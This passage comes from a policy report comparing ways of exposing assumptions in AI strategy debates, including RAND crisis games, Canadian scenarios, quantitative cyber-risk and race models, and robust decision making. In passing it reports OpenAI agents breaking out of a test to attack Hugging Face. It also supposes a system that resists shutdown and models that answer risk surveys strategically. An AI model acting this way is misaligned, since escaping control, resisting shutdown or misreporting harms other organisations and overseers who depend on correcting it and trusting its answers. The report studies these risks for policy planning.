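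Both teams predicted that AI would remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. The attack on Hugging Face supports this prediction. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company concluded on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out. The attack began in a test, which seems to conflict with the claim that risks arise from deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that connecting agents to the internet is a kind of deployment. If so, outside controls would have to cover a laboratory's internal work, which brings their policy closer to Pace.

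The two teams' agreement that AI won't operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI is harder to score, because they didn't say how long "long" is. The attack lasted about three days. They also expected automation to accelerate research, "but not dramatically so", while Amodei says progress has been drastically faster since the summer. As evidence, his company, Anthropic, reports that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, but Anthropic's own models made those ratings. A larger share of automated work also doesn't show how much faster research is going overall, which is what the two teams forecast.

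Recent evidence most challenges the forecast that AI systems still won't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, many with proofs that a computer can check. Whether this counts as independent scientific discovery depends on whether mathematics is a science and on how much people guided the model. Anthropic's claim that Claude helped to discover an enzyme system is a weaker counterexample. In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a Copenhagen group told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

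Other forecasts can't be checked for years. For example, the authors said that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. That is almost impossible to refute, because someone who wouldn't be surprised by failure might not be surprised by success either. Each author could have made the forecast testable by giving a probability.

### RAND's two prerequisites

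At RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for agreement at a higher level in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that to realise the benefits of AI, humanity needs an "ecosystem" in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture that keeps competing powers stable enough for anyone to build that ecosystem. They want to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies. Yuan (2026), in an introduction of the same title to a Chinese translation from Fudan University, describes the two poles as those who insist on rapid progress and those who see AI as an existential threat. Yuan was most struck by the suggestion that the United States and China both want to avoid futures that take away their capacity to determine their own course.

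All three groups in the example could accept both prerequisites without changing their minds. The Accelerate group thinks a country loses its self-determination when a rival gets ahead, and the Pace group thinks everybody loses it when AI escapes control. One person may expect stability to come from American dominance and another from a treaty. At this level, the framework leaves them disagreeing about what "agency" and "stability" mean. Speakers in the podcast study often left definitions of this kind unstated.

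A joint statement could still help surface assumptions if an organiser turned it into a question. Each group would describe the most likely way for its country to lose control of its own future, then say which events would lead there. Participants could then compare the Accelerate group's beliefs about rivals with the Pace group's beliefs about control, and see that both fears might be justified. Agreeing on the prerequisites without discussing those events would make the meeting more pleasant but reveal little about the groups' assumptions.

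In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a more practical attempt, a meeting of two members of Congress with experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere. The participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could pose serious risks, although timelines were uncertain and the meaning of AGI was contested, and looked for "no-regrets" actions that the American government could take. That phrase is slightly too generous, because backup systems cost money even if a country never needs them, so a strategy that includes them will do a little worse in a mild future than one that doesn't. People who call such spending "no-regrets" assume the cost is small enough to ignore.

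### Acting out a crisis

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, people act on their beliefs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the format. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation, and usually play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they discuss options that their imaginary staff has prepared. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and at the end the players reconsider their first recommendations. Note-takers record the discussion, and RAND analysts then identify the issues it depended on and the capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

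The Robot Insurgency scenario shows how a crisis exercise can reveal an assumption that the choice of response depends on. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. Players considered it an act of war if China was responsible. If it was terrorists, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. A government can't prepare for war with China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so the choice depends on who the players think is responsible. They also identified actions worth taking in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. In the second turn, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

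Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times, with 50 players. Only 17 were current or former government officials or staff, and the other 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. One session had a single government participant and nine junior analysts. The analysts' behaviour is limited evidence of what a cabinet would do. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario and the options from one session to the next.

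Girven, of RAND, counts 52 sessions in the whole series, covering nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is roughly 13 people each time. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, took the format to Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials, a group closer to the people who would make the real decisions, played members of a cabinet.

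### Two Moonshots

RAND ran six games of the scenario closest to the dispute over Pace. At the usual size, these would have involved 60 to 96 players in total if nobody took part twice. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario's two turns. In the first, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend 200 billion dollars on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have crossed a threshold that represents AGI and asks the government for direct support.

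Players had to decide whether to believe two claims about capability. China's timetable implied that AGI was a year away, and the American company said it had already arrived. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims independently. How much time they thought they had to respond depended partly on what they meant by AGI, so in this crisis people who skipped the definition would have disagreed about the deadline without knowing why. This complicates the stated aim of RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the research centre behind the exercises, which is to find analytic common ground that moves beyond disagreements over definitions.

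The players' main assumption about *rivals* concerned whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who thought it would were more willing to help American developers at the risk of destabilising relations with China. They wanted a quick way to find out whether such an advantage would last and what it would consist of. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or countering China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China.

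This is the split between Accelerate and Pace, and the exercise connects each side to a belief that somebody could investigate. It doesn't show that players held the belief before they chose a side, because a player who arrived wanting to beat China had a strong reason to argue that the first-mover advantage would last.

Players' assumptions about *authority* were less prominent but at least as important. The more aggressive responses would require the government to bypass its normal procedures. Players often proposed investing capital, relaxing energy rules and giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data, and they also wanted a framework for dealing with the companies. These plans assume that the president's advisers can get the money and legal powers in time and that the companies will cooperate on acceptable terms. In the standard format, everyone plays for the same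 government and nobody plays the company, Congress or China, so the scenario writer decides how they behave.

The writer also decides what the crisis is about. Both turns of Two Moonshots concern who gets to AGI first, so it is natural to see the problem as a race. The same people might have supported Pace more if the American company had reported that its new system had resisted shutdown, and had asked for time. Other scenarios seem to shape the answers similarly. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. People who had just spent two hours on a pandemic were likely to suggest this, though it may still be an excellent idea. The more informative finding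 is that their responses depended on whether they saw AI as a game changer for biological weapons or only as a way to make existing threats stronger.

### Five futures in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 Canadian security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent the day discussing five possible worlds in 2030, without having to act out a decision in any of them. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, organised the exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what someone said but not who said it.

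Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, built the five worlds from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. In one world, AI stalls near its current level. In another, advanced AI short of AGI leaves society vulnerable. Superintelligence exists in the other three. Several developers have controllable superintelligence in one, a single developer has it in another, and it is out of control in the third.

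Participants received a background paper with the scenarios before the workshop, so most of the assumptions came from the organisers. The report's main finding is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. This is close to the workshop's premise. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that they chose scenarios to draw attention to neglected risks, and that the report's final contents don't necessarily reflect every participant's views. Their scenarios do include a stall in progress, an option that critics of the LEAP panel found lacking there.

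Five scenarios leave many combinations out. Combining the five listed rates of progress with just three levels of control and three arrangements of developers gives 45 possible worlds, which is more than a workshop can discuss, though a computer can generate and compare them. In the five chosen scenarios, AI gets fully out of control only once it is superintelligent. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 without being superintelligent, and a government that had prepared only for those scenarios might have thought the warning signs belonged to a much later problem.

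The Ottawa workshop showed each participant several futures, which makes it harder to treat one of them as the default. But someone can agree that all five futures deserve attention without saying which risk they would accept to avoid another. RAND's players see only one future, but they have to make that choice. A government could combine the two formats by asking the same officials for a recommendation in three or four short scenarios, then looking for the belief that changed whenever the recommendation did.

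### Adding a comparison group

The joint authors volunteered and were already on good terms. Narayanan and Kapoor had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations over the previous year. People who expect AI to stall, or who want to ban it, might not have signed the same eleven points. A fairer trial of joint writing would pair opponents who hadn't chosen each other and have each side privately list the policies it would accept before they began. An organiser could then count how many agreements appeared only after the two sides worked together.

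Neither RAND nor CIGI compared its participants with a similar group that spent the time differently, so their reports can't show whether an exercise reveals more assumptions than a good briefing. RAND is well placed to test this because it runs the same short scenario repeatedly. Smith and colleagues already plan to rerun theirs with new capabilities, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly, to see whether these help.

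The same approach could test how much an assumption affects players' recommendations. In half of the Two Moonshots sessions, chosen at random, players would be told in the briefing that a lead in AGI probably lasts for years, and in the other half that it probably fades within months. They would write down their recommendation before the discussion and again after it. If both halves made similar recommendations, the first-mover advantage matters less to the choice than the players said it did. Because people in one room influence each other, each session counts as one observation, however many people attend. Six sessions could therefore detect only a very large difference, but the 52 that RAND had already run would have been enough for a useful experiment.

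## Technical risk models and the judgements they contain

RAND would need dozens of sessions to find out how much one belief affects its players' recommendations. An analyst with a mathematical model of the same problem can change one number and recalculate within seconds. But someone has to choose the other numbers, the events the model includes and the unit for measuring harm. Those choices are also assumptions, and are easy to overlook because the minister usually sees only the final figure.

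### From a scenario to a figure

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a six-step procedure for estimating the harm people could do with help from language models. They have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. They think it would also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but make no such claim for diffuse harms such as damage to the labour market. The table shows where judgement enters at each step.

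| Step | What the analysts do | What somebody has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Choose scenarios | Pick a few combinations of attacker, target and type of attack | These few represent the rest |
| Break them into parts | List the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps of an attack and the damage from a success | The list is complete, and an attack fails if any step fails |
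| Set a baseline | Estimate every part for a world without useful AI, using past incidents | The records are accurate and still apply |
| Choose indicators | Match each part to a benchmark | Success on a test says something about a real attack |
| Estimate the effect of AI | Ask experts how each part would change if AI could solve harder test tasks | Experts can make that leap |
| Combine the estimates | Fit a curve to each estimate, draw values from the curves many times and multiply them | The curves have the right shape, and the model includes the links between the parts |

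An invented case shows how the parts combine. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 20 small companies a year. An attack has four steps, each of which works half the time, and a successful attack does $200,000 of damage. The expected damage in a year is

100 × 20 × 0.5⁴ × $200,000 = $25 million

Now suppose experts think that AI would raise the number of groups to 120, the attempts to 30 and the chance of success at each step to 60 per cent. The expected damage becomes

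120 × 30 × 0.6⁴ × $200,000 ≈ $93 million

No single estimate rose by more than half, but the total nearly quadrupled. If the analyst had described the attack in only two steps, and the experts had again judged each step a fifth more likely to succeed, the damage would have risen 2.6 times. An expert who thinks AI makes attackers "a fifth better at everything" will therefore give a higher risk estimate the more steps the analyst divides the attack into. Murray and colleagues favour detail because it shows where defences would help most, but they warn that experts may imagine different methods at each step, so that the combined estimates describe an attack no one could carry out.

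The estimates come from a version of the Delphi method, whose core principles, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), are repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. Each expert considers a question such as "If a given test task is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to that system to develop a certain type of malware?" The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. The experts then meet to discuss their reasons, and each estimates again alone. Meeting lets them question each other properly, but it protects less well than anonymous written feedback against deferring to a famous colleague.

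A structured procedure can't remove every bias. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, note that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, highly publicised failure. A panel that met in August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, might have given higher estimates than it would have in June. Some of that increase would have been justified, but the procedure provides no way to determine how much.

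Fitting the curves also affects the result. For quantities such as damage, the analysts use a curve whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the fitted curve runs from $100,000 to $900,000 and the most likely value is $200,000, the mean is $300,000. The total is then 50% higher than if the analyst had used the most likely value. Using the mean is sensible when a few attacks cost far more than usual, but it makes the result depend heavily on the highest value, which experts have the least evidence about.

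Links between the parts are harder to handle. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with five parts has ten possible pairs and a model with ten parts has 45, so most current models assume that the parts vary independently. Murray and colleagues include some links, since each step's chance depends on the previous step having succeeded, but they leave out the likelihood that easier attacks will attract more attackers. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be very useful to criminals, with 150 groups succeeding 15 per cent of the time, or of little use, with 50 groups succeeding 5 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two averages (100 groups and 10 per cent) gives 10 successes per round of attacks, but the correct average is 12.5.

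Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, not the full spread of attacks. When a few disasters cause most of the harm, the method will probably underestimate the total, so they recommend modelling extreme cases separately. A government choosing between Pace and Accelerate is mainly worried about those extreme cases.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

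*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a powerful state. In seven of them, attackers with the best AI of October 2025 were expected to do more damage than attackers without it. The expected damage rose further when the researchers assumed that AI could solve every task in their two benchmarks. The increases came mainly from more frequent attacks in some scenarios and from a higher chance of success in others.

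The finding that seven of the nine scenarios showed an increase is less informative than it sounds, because the researchers had already excluded scenarios where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. The two scenarios that showed no increase are arguably more surprising.

Most of the figures also came from a language model. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effects of AI, and nine agreed. Each of the nine made and then revised 50 estimates for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts and make the estimates. One human expert checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

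The researchers could compare the two panels on the ransomware scenario. The language model's probability estimates were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the panels' figures for the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. Both panels used the same scenario, steps and benchmarks, so the gap shows how much a result can depend on who supplies the estimates.

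The human panel isn't necessarily the one to trust. Nine people who accepted an invitation may not be typical of the 43, and Murray and colleagues found that the experts varied widely in whether they gave broader ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. But Jackson and colleagues call it circular to ask a language model how dangerous language models are, and they worry that more capable systems might recognise such an exercise and answer strategically. They also expect policymakers to trust machine estimates less than human ones, even where the machine forecasts equally well.

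One benchmark consists of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws. Neither tests whether AI can trick an employee into revealing a password, so the researchers also had to assume that they could estimate an AI system's persuasiveness from its technical skill. The scores would understate the danger of a system that is poor at hacking but excellent at deception.

All nine scenarios involve human attackers who use AI as a tool. Experts had told Murray and colleagues that AI agents might become attackers, but the team favoured historically common scenarios because they expected novel ones to make up a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Seven months after they published, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a human criminal directing them. One incident doesn't show that such attacks cause a large share of the damage, but it does show that modellers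 can leave out an important kind of event for a reason that seemed sound at the time. Careful work in the later steps can't correct that omission.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that critics can identify which ones they disagree with. That is a good reason to publish, but a minister who receives only the total cannot tell which of the numbers behind it they disagree with.

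### A race in four numbers

Another kind of technical model represents what countries would do if each pursued its own interests. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), describes two identical countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline speed or to accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one will get AGI first.

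Four numbers determine the outcome. The country that arrives first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents catastrophic risks such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons or a war between great powers.

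Take *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 40 − *c* |
| Accelerate | 80 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If *c* is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does: 70 against 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 against 30 if it accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and receive 50 each, although they would have had 60 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In general, accelerating is the best choice in every case when

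(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the improvement in a country's chance of winning multiplied by what it gains from winning. Here it is 0.25 × 80 = 20.

If *c* rises to 30, an agreement to hold back could last, because a country whose rival holds back now gets 60 by doing the same and only 50 by accelerating. But if the rival accelerates, the country still does better by accelerating too, with 30 against 10. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are now both stable, and which one happens depends on what each country expects of the other. On these numbers, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. This threshold is the left side of the inequality divided by *c*, so it falls as the catastrophe gets worse.

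The players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise were divided over first-mover advantage. In the model, the size of that advantage matters only to the extent that accelerating improves a country's chance of getting there first. If *x* were 0.45 instead of 0.25, a prize of 80 would justify a cost of only 4. A government that doubts whether extra speed would change the winner can therefore favour restraint even if it believes the prize is enormous.

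Abraham and colleagues describe their model as mathematically neutral. The algebra is neutral, but the payoffs contain several contestable assumptions. One is that AGI brings no catastrophic cost if both countries develop it at the baseline speed. People who think nobody yet knows how to build AGI safely would reject this assumption, and the model has no outcome in which nobody builds it.

The model also assumes that acceleration itself causes the harm, so both countries lose *c* as soon as either accelerates, even if the more careful country wins. Suppose instead that they lose *c* only if an accelerating country wins, and that *c* is 100. Against an accelerating rival, holding back gives 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × (20 − 100) = −35, while accelerating gives −40. Against a rival that holds back, holding back gives 60 and accelerating gives 5. Holding back is then better whatever the rival does,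 because a careful country that wins prevents the disaster. Under the original payoffs, no value of *c* makes holding back better in both cases.

Neither version is obviously right. If the danger is a war that breaks out during the race, the harm doesn't depend on who would have won, and the original payoffs are reasonable. If the danger is an uncontrolled system, who builds it matters a great deal. A government that used the model without asking what *c* stood for could draw the wrong conclusion even if its calculations were correct.

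Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which AGI may arrive in any round, and countries collect smaller benefits from AI in the meantime. When *c* is 10 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable if it brings at least 1.1 more per round in ordinary benefits than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 10. Believing that AGI is near therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, which is awkward for supporters of Pace who give short timelines as their reason for slowing down.

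The paper lists many other changes that could alter the result, including a benefit from arriving second and differences in how the two countries perceive the risk. These differences matter in practice because if American leaders think *c* is small and Chinese leaders think it is large, the two governments are not playing the game in the table.

### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

The cybersecurity experts gave ranges with their estimates, but people in public debates about AI catastrophe are usually asked for a single probability. Lohn (2026) objects in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that one number can't separate randomness from ignorance. He proposes asking for three numbers that add up to one: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and ignorance, which is whatever remains.

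He explains this with a six-sided die on which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, the evidence against it is 2/6, and ignorance is 3/6. Lohn calls the evidence for an outcome its *belief*. Its *plausibility* is one minus the evidence against it, here 4/6, because up to four faces could have stars. A reasonable estimate of the *probability* is 1/3, since one of the three faces you have seen has a star. Someone placing a small bet would want to know the probability, but someone who would die if a star came up might care more about the plausibility.

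Lohn calculates the probability of an outcome by dividing the evidence for it by all the evidence, for and against. Very different amounts of evidence can therefore produce the same probability.

| | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Belief | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Plausibility | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| Meaning for a minister | The evidence is complete and points to a one-in-four chance | Almost nothing is known, and nobody can rule out a catastrophe |

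In the left-hand case, more research would not change the estimate, so the minister has to decide whether a one-in-four chance is acceptable. In the right-hand case, a little good evidence could change the estimate completely, so the minister has a strong reason to pay for research, and perhaps to choose a strategy that is easy to reverse.

In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the concerned group's starting median probability was 0.25, but nobody asked its members how much weight they gave to catastrophe, to no catastrophe, and to the unknown. Lohn shows that the two groups in that study could have had the same belief in catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much remains unknown. For example, a skeptic could assign 0.0005 to catastrophe, 0.4995 to no catastrophe and 0.5 to the unknown, while a concerned participant assigned 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998.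 Leaving out the unknown share, the skeptic would give a probability of 0.001 and the concerned participant 0.25. This is a mathematical possibility, and Lohn reads the participants' arguments as suggesting that the two groups did differ in belief.

Converting to a probability requires another assumption. Lohn's formula divides the ignorance in the same ratio as the evidence, one part for to three parts against, which gives the right-hand case a probability of 0.25. In a footnote, however, he describes ignorance as, in effect, an even starting point of 0.5. Taken literally, that would split the ignorance equally and give a probability of 0.499. Because 99.6 per cent of the question is unknown, the rule for dividing the unknown part determines the answer.

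Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief and update it as evidence arrives, can reply that ordinary probability already expresses the difference between a well-supported estimate and a weakly supported one. Two people might each estimate a 25 per cent probability that an AI model will fail its next safety test, one after seeing 250 failures in 1,000 tests and the other after seeing one failure in four. If the model fails that test, the first person's estimate rises to 25.1 per cent and the second's to 40 per cent. A probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible failure rate is, captures this without new mathematics.

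They can also say that a minister eventually has to act. If a government would choose Pace whenever the risk was above 10 per cent, the right-hand case doesn't settle the choice, because the belief is far below 10 per cent and the plausibility is far above it. The government needs a further rule for how to treat ignorance, and a Bayesian would call that rule an undeclared probability.

Lohn answers that a distribution imposes a structure that analysts can seldom justify. This is a good point about catastrophes, since nobody has even four tests to count. But his three numbers are also guesses. He admits they might be less accurate than probabilities because forecasters have had less practice with them, and says his main aim is to help people think about and communicate risk.

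Combining several experts' numbers causes more serious trouble. The traditional method, Dempster's rule, multiplies the experts' numbers wherever they are compatible, discards the conflict, and scales up the rest until it adds to one. Suppose two investigators are studying a cyberattack like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. One is 99 per cent certain that China did it, the other is 99 per cent certain that a rogue AI did, and each gives terrorists the remaining 1 per cent. Because terrorists are the only suspects that both consider possible, Dempster's rule assigns them 100 per cent. The example follows a famous objection by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Yager's rule, an alternative that Lohn also describes, counts the conflict as ignorance, so the result here would be almost total ignorance, which is much more sensible.

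The choice of rule also matters for the main disagreement over AI. The next table shows the results of combining one expert's probability of 25 per cent with another's of 0.1 per cent, assuming that neither admits any ignorance.

| Method | Combined chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.03% |
| Yager's rule | Belief 0.03%, plausibility 25% |
| Logarithmic pooling (the geometric mean of the odds) | 1.8% |
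| Simple average | 12.6% |

Dempster's rule gives a lower figure than either expert did. It treats their opinions as independent evidence, and both think a catastrophe is more likely not to happen, so combining their opinions makes it seem even less likely. Experts on AI risk have mostly read the same papers, and Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for such cases. But switching to it changes the answer about fiftyfold, and switching to a simple average changes it even more. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and conflicting results and calls this an important shortcoming.

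His simplest recommendation is that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against. This avoids the problem, takes two minutes, and needs no rule for combining the answers. A Bayesian could use the answers too. These questions should be a routine part of any briefing on AI risk, but the formal methods for combining the answers need much more testing before a government relies on them.

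### What calculation adds

People who argue without a technical model still make most of the same assumptions, and they have fewer ways to notice when they contradict themselves. In the ransomware study, one expert estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than its baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. The language model sometimes gave a lower estimate of how much an AI system would help criminals if it could solve a harder task than if it could solve only easier ones, although the question stated that the more capable system could do both. Such mistakes are easy to see in a table of estimates but would probably go unnoticed in a debate.

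Models can also show that a heated dispute hardly matters. Murray and colleagues didn't ask their experts how AI would affect steps that attackers already complete at least 85 per cent of the time. Even perfect AI could raise the success rate of such a step only from 85 to 100 per cent, which would increase the total damage by at most 18 per cent. The number of attackers has no such ceiling, so a disagreement about how many new criminals AI will attract could matter ten times as much as one about whether it will write flawless phishing emails.

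Measurements help too, even imperfect ones. A benchmark score gives people with opposite views of AI a common starting point, and when a new model is released, analysts can read its estimated risk off the same curve. Jackson and colleagues add that several rough models may be more useful than one elaborate model. If they disagree about the total damage but agree that one defence would prevent more of it than another, a government can act on the ranking. Where the models disagree, analysts can look for the assumption responsible. (They can also run a model over many combinations of assumptions without agreeing on any probabilities.)

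The biggest weakness of these models is that nobody can check them against what they are meant to predict. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues also think many current models give something like a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. A low total from such a model is therefore poor evidence that Accelerate is safe, though a high one would be a good reason to worry.

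### Technical models and stakeholder methods compared

Stakeholder methods here means the planning exercises, debates, adversarial collaborations and crisis games in which people state their own assumptions and challenge other people's.

| | Technical models | Stakeholder methods |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What follows from these assumptions, and which of them matter most? | What does each side assume, and where do the sides conflict? |
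| Inputs | Incident records, test results and expert estimates | Participants' arguments, experience and interests |
| Values | Built into the unit of harm and the payoffs | Open to debate, if somebody raises them |
| How errors come to light | Contradictory estimates, sensitivity tests and, for common harms, later data | Objections from people who disagree |
| Cost | High for each new model, low for each rerun | Low to high for each session, and about the same for each repeat |
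| Who can contest the result | Mostly specialists | Anyone who takes part |

The two approaches produce different information even when applied to the same problem. A government can use Abraham and colleagues' four-number model to work out how large a first-mover advantage would have to be to justify a race. The players in Two Moonshots noticed that the government might lack the legal powers to run one, a possibility the model does not include.

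Their inputs overlap more than the table suggests. When Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate the effects of AI and then discuss their reasons, they are running a small stakeholder exercise inside a technical model. The participants are all specialists, which makes sense for a question about malware. The choice of scenarios would benefit from a wider group, because that choice determines whose losses the model counts.

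Value judgements enter a technical model early and are then hard to see. The nine cyber models measure all harm in dollars, so an attack on a hospital counts only for its financial cost. In the race model, someone has to express a catastrophe and a national advantage in the same units. No calculation can determine how much risk is acceptable, either. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, a limit that people had to choose. Stakeholder methods at least let people argue about such choices, although the study of podcast interviews found that speakers often leave their values unstated.

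Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review catches errors by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to an expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, though the test involved one person and a field with plenty of records. They also point out that a model needs review if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the real figures don't change. A SAST group that wrongly rates an assumption as certain has no such figures to check it against, so it depends on an opponent who knows the rating is wrong.

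A single cyber model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. That is far more than a two-hour crisis exercise needs but less than the eight-week adversarial collaboration took, so neither approach is always quicker. Once the technical model exists, changing an assumption takes almost no effort, whereas RAND has to find another dozen people to test a different assumption in a crisis exercise.

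Publishing every estimate makes a technical model easier to contest, but mainly for people who can follow a network of probabilities. A nurse could easily explain why dollars are a poor measure of the harm from an attack on her hospital, but she would first have to learn that the model used them. The analysts would also have to be willing to rerun the model with a different measure.

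## Testing AI strategies across many possible futures

A technical model takes little effort to rerun, so an analyst can test many sets of assumptions instead of settling on one before she starts. She can collect the assumptions that the Pace, Accelerate and Resilience groups disagree about, run the model on thousands of combinations, and see where each strategy fails. Robust decision making (RDM), a method from RAND, is the best-established procedure for doing this.

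*Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) distinguishes two ways of using a model, following Steven Bankes, who also worked on RDM. Consolidative modelling combines what is known into a single credible model that stands in for the real system. Exploratory modelling runs many plausible models and maps how the conclusions change from one to the next. The useful information is the pattern across all the runs, so no single run has to be an accurate prediction.

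*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method that combines decision analysis, assumption-based planning, scenarios and exploratory modelling. As in assumption-based planning, analysts start with a plan and look for what could make it fail. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this running the analysis backward. In the usual order, which it calls predict-then-act, experts agree on a forecast and then choose the best action for it. If they can't agree, the decision stalls, and if they agree on a wrong forecast, the plan may fail. Analysts using RDM ask what someone would have to believe to prefer one option to another, which is close to the question SAST groups ask about their stakeholders.

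### From a dispute to a set of futures

The parties begin by listing four things together.

| What they list | In the choice between the three strategies |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties | The size of the country's lead, the rival's speed, whether safeguards keep up |
| Actions | Slow frontier training, remove barriers, fund defences, or some mixture |
| Relationships | How a slowdown changes the lead, how defences change the damage from an attack |
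| Measures | Risk of catastrophe, medical progress, national security, who bears the losses |

Stakeholders' values enter in the last row. The nurse who thinks dollars are a poor measure of the harm from an attack on her hospital can say so there, before anyone builds the model.

The analyst then runs the model many times. In the SAST exercise, the Pace and Accelerate groups narrowed their argument to two questions: how big the lead is, and how much the rival's speed depends on the leader's. Neither group has to win that argument first. Suppose the leader runs at half speed for a year. The analyst lets the lead be any whole number of months from 1 to 12 and lets the rival keep 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 per cent of its normal speed. That makes 72 futures. If the lead is *L* months and the rival keeps a share *s* of its speed, the lead after a year is

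*L* − 12 × (*s* − 0.5)

Here, Pace counts as failing if the answer is below zero, as when a four-month lead over a rival at full speed becomes a two-month deficit. This happens in 15 of the 72 futures.

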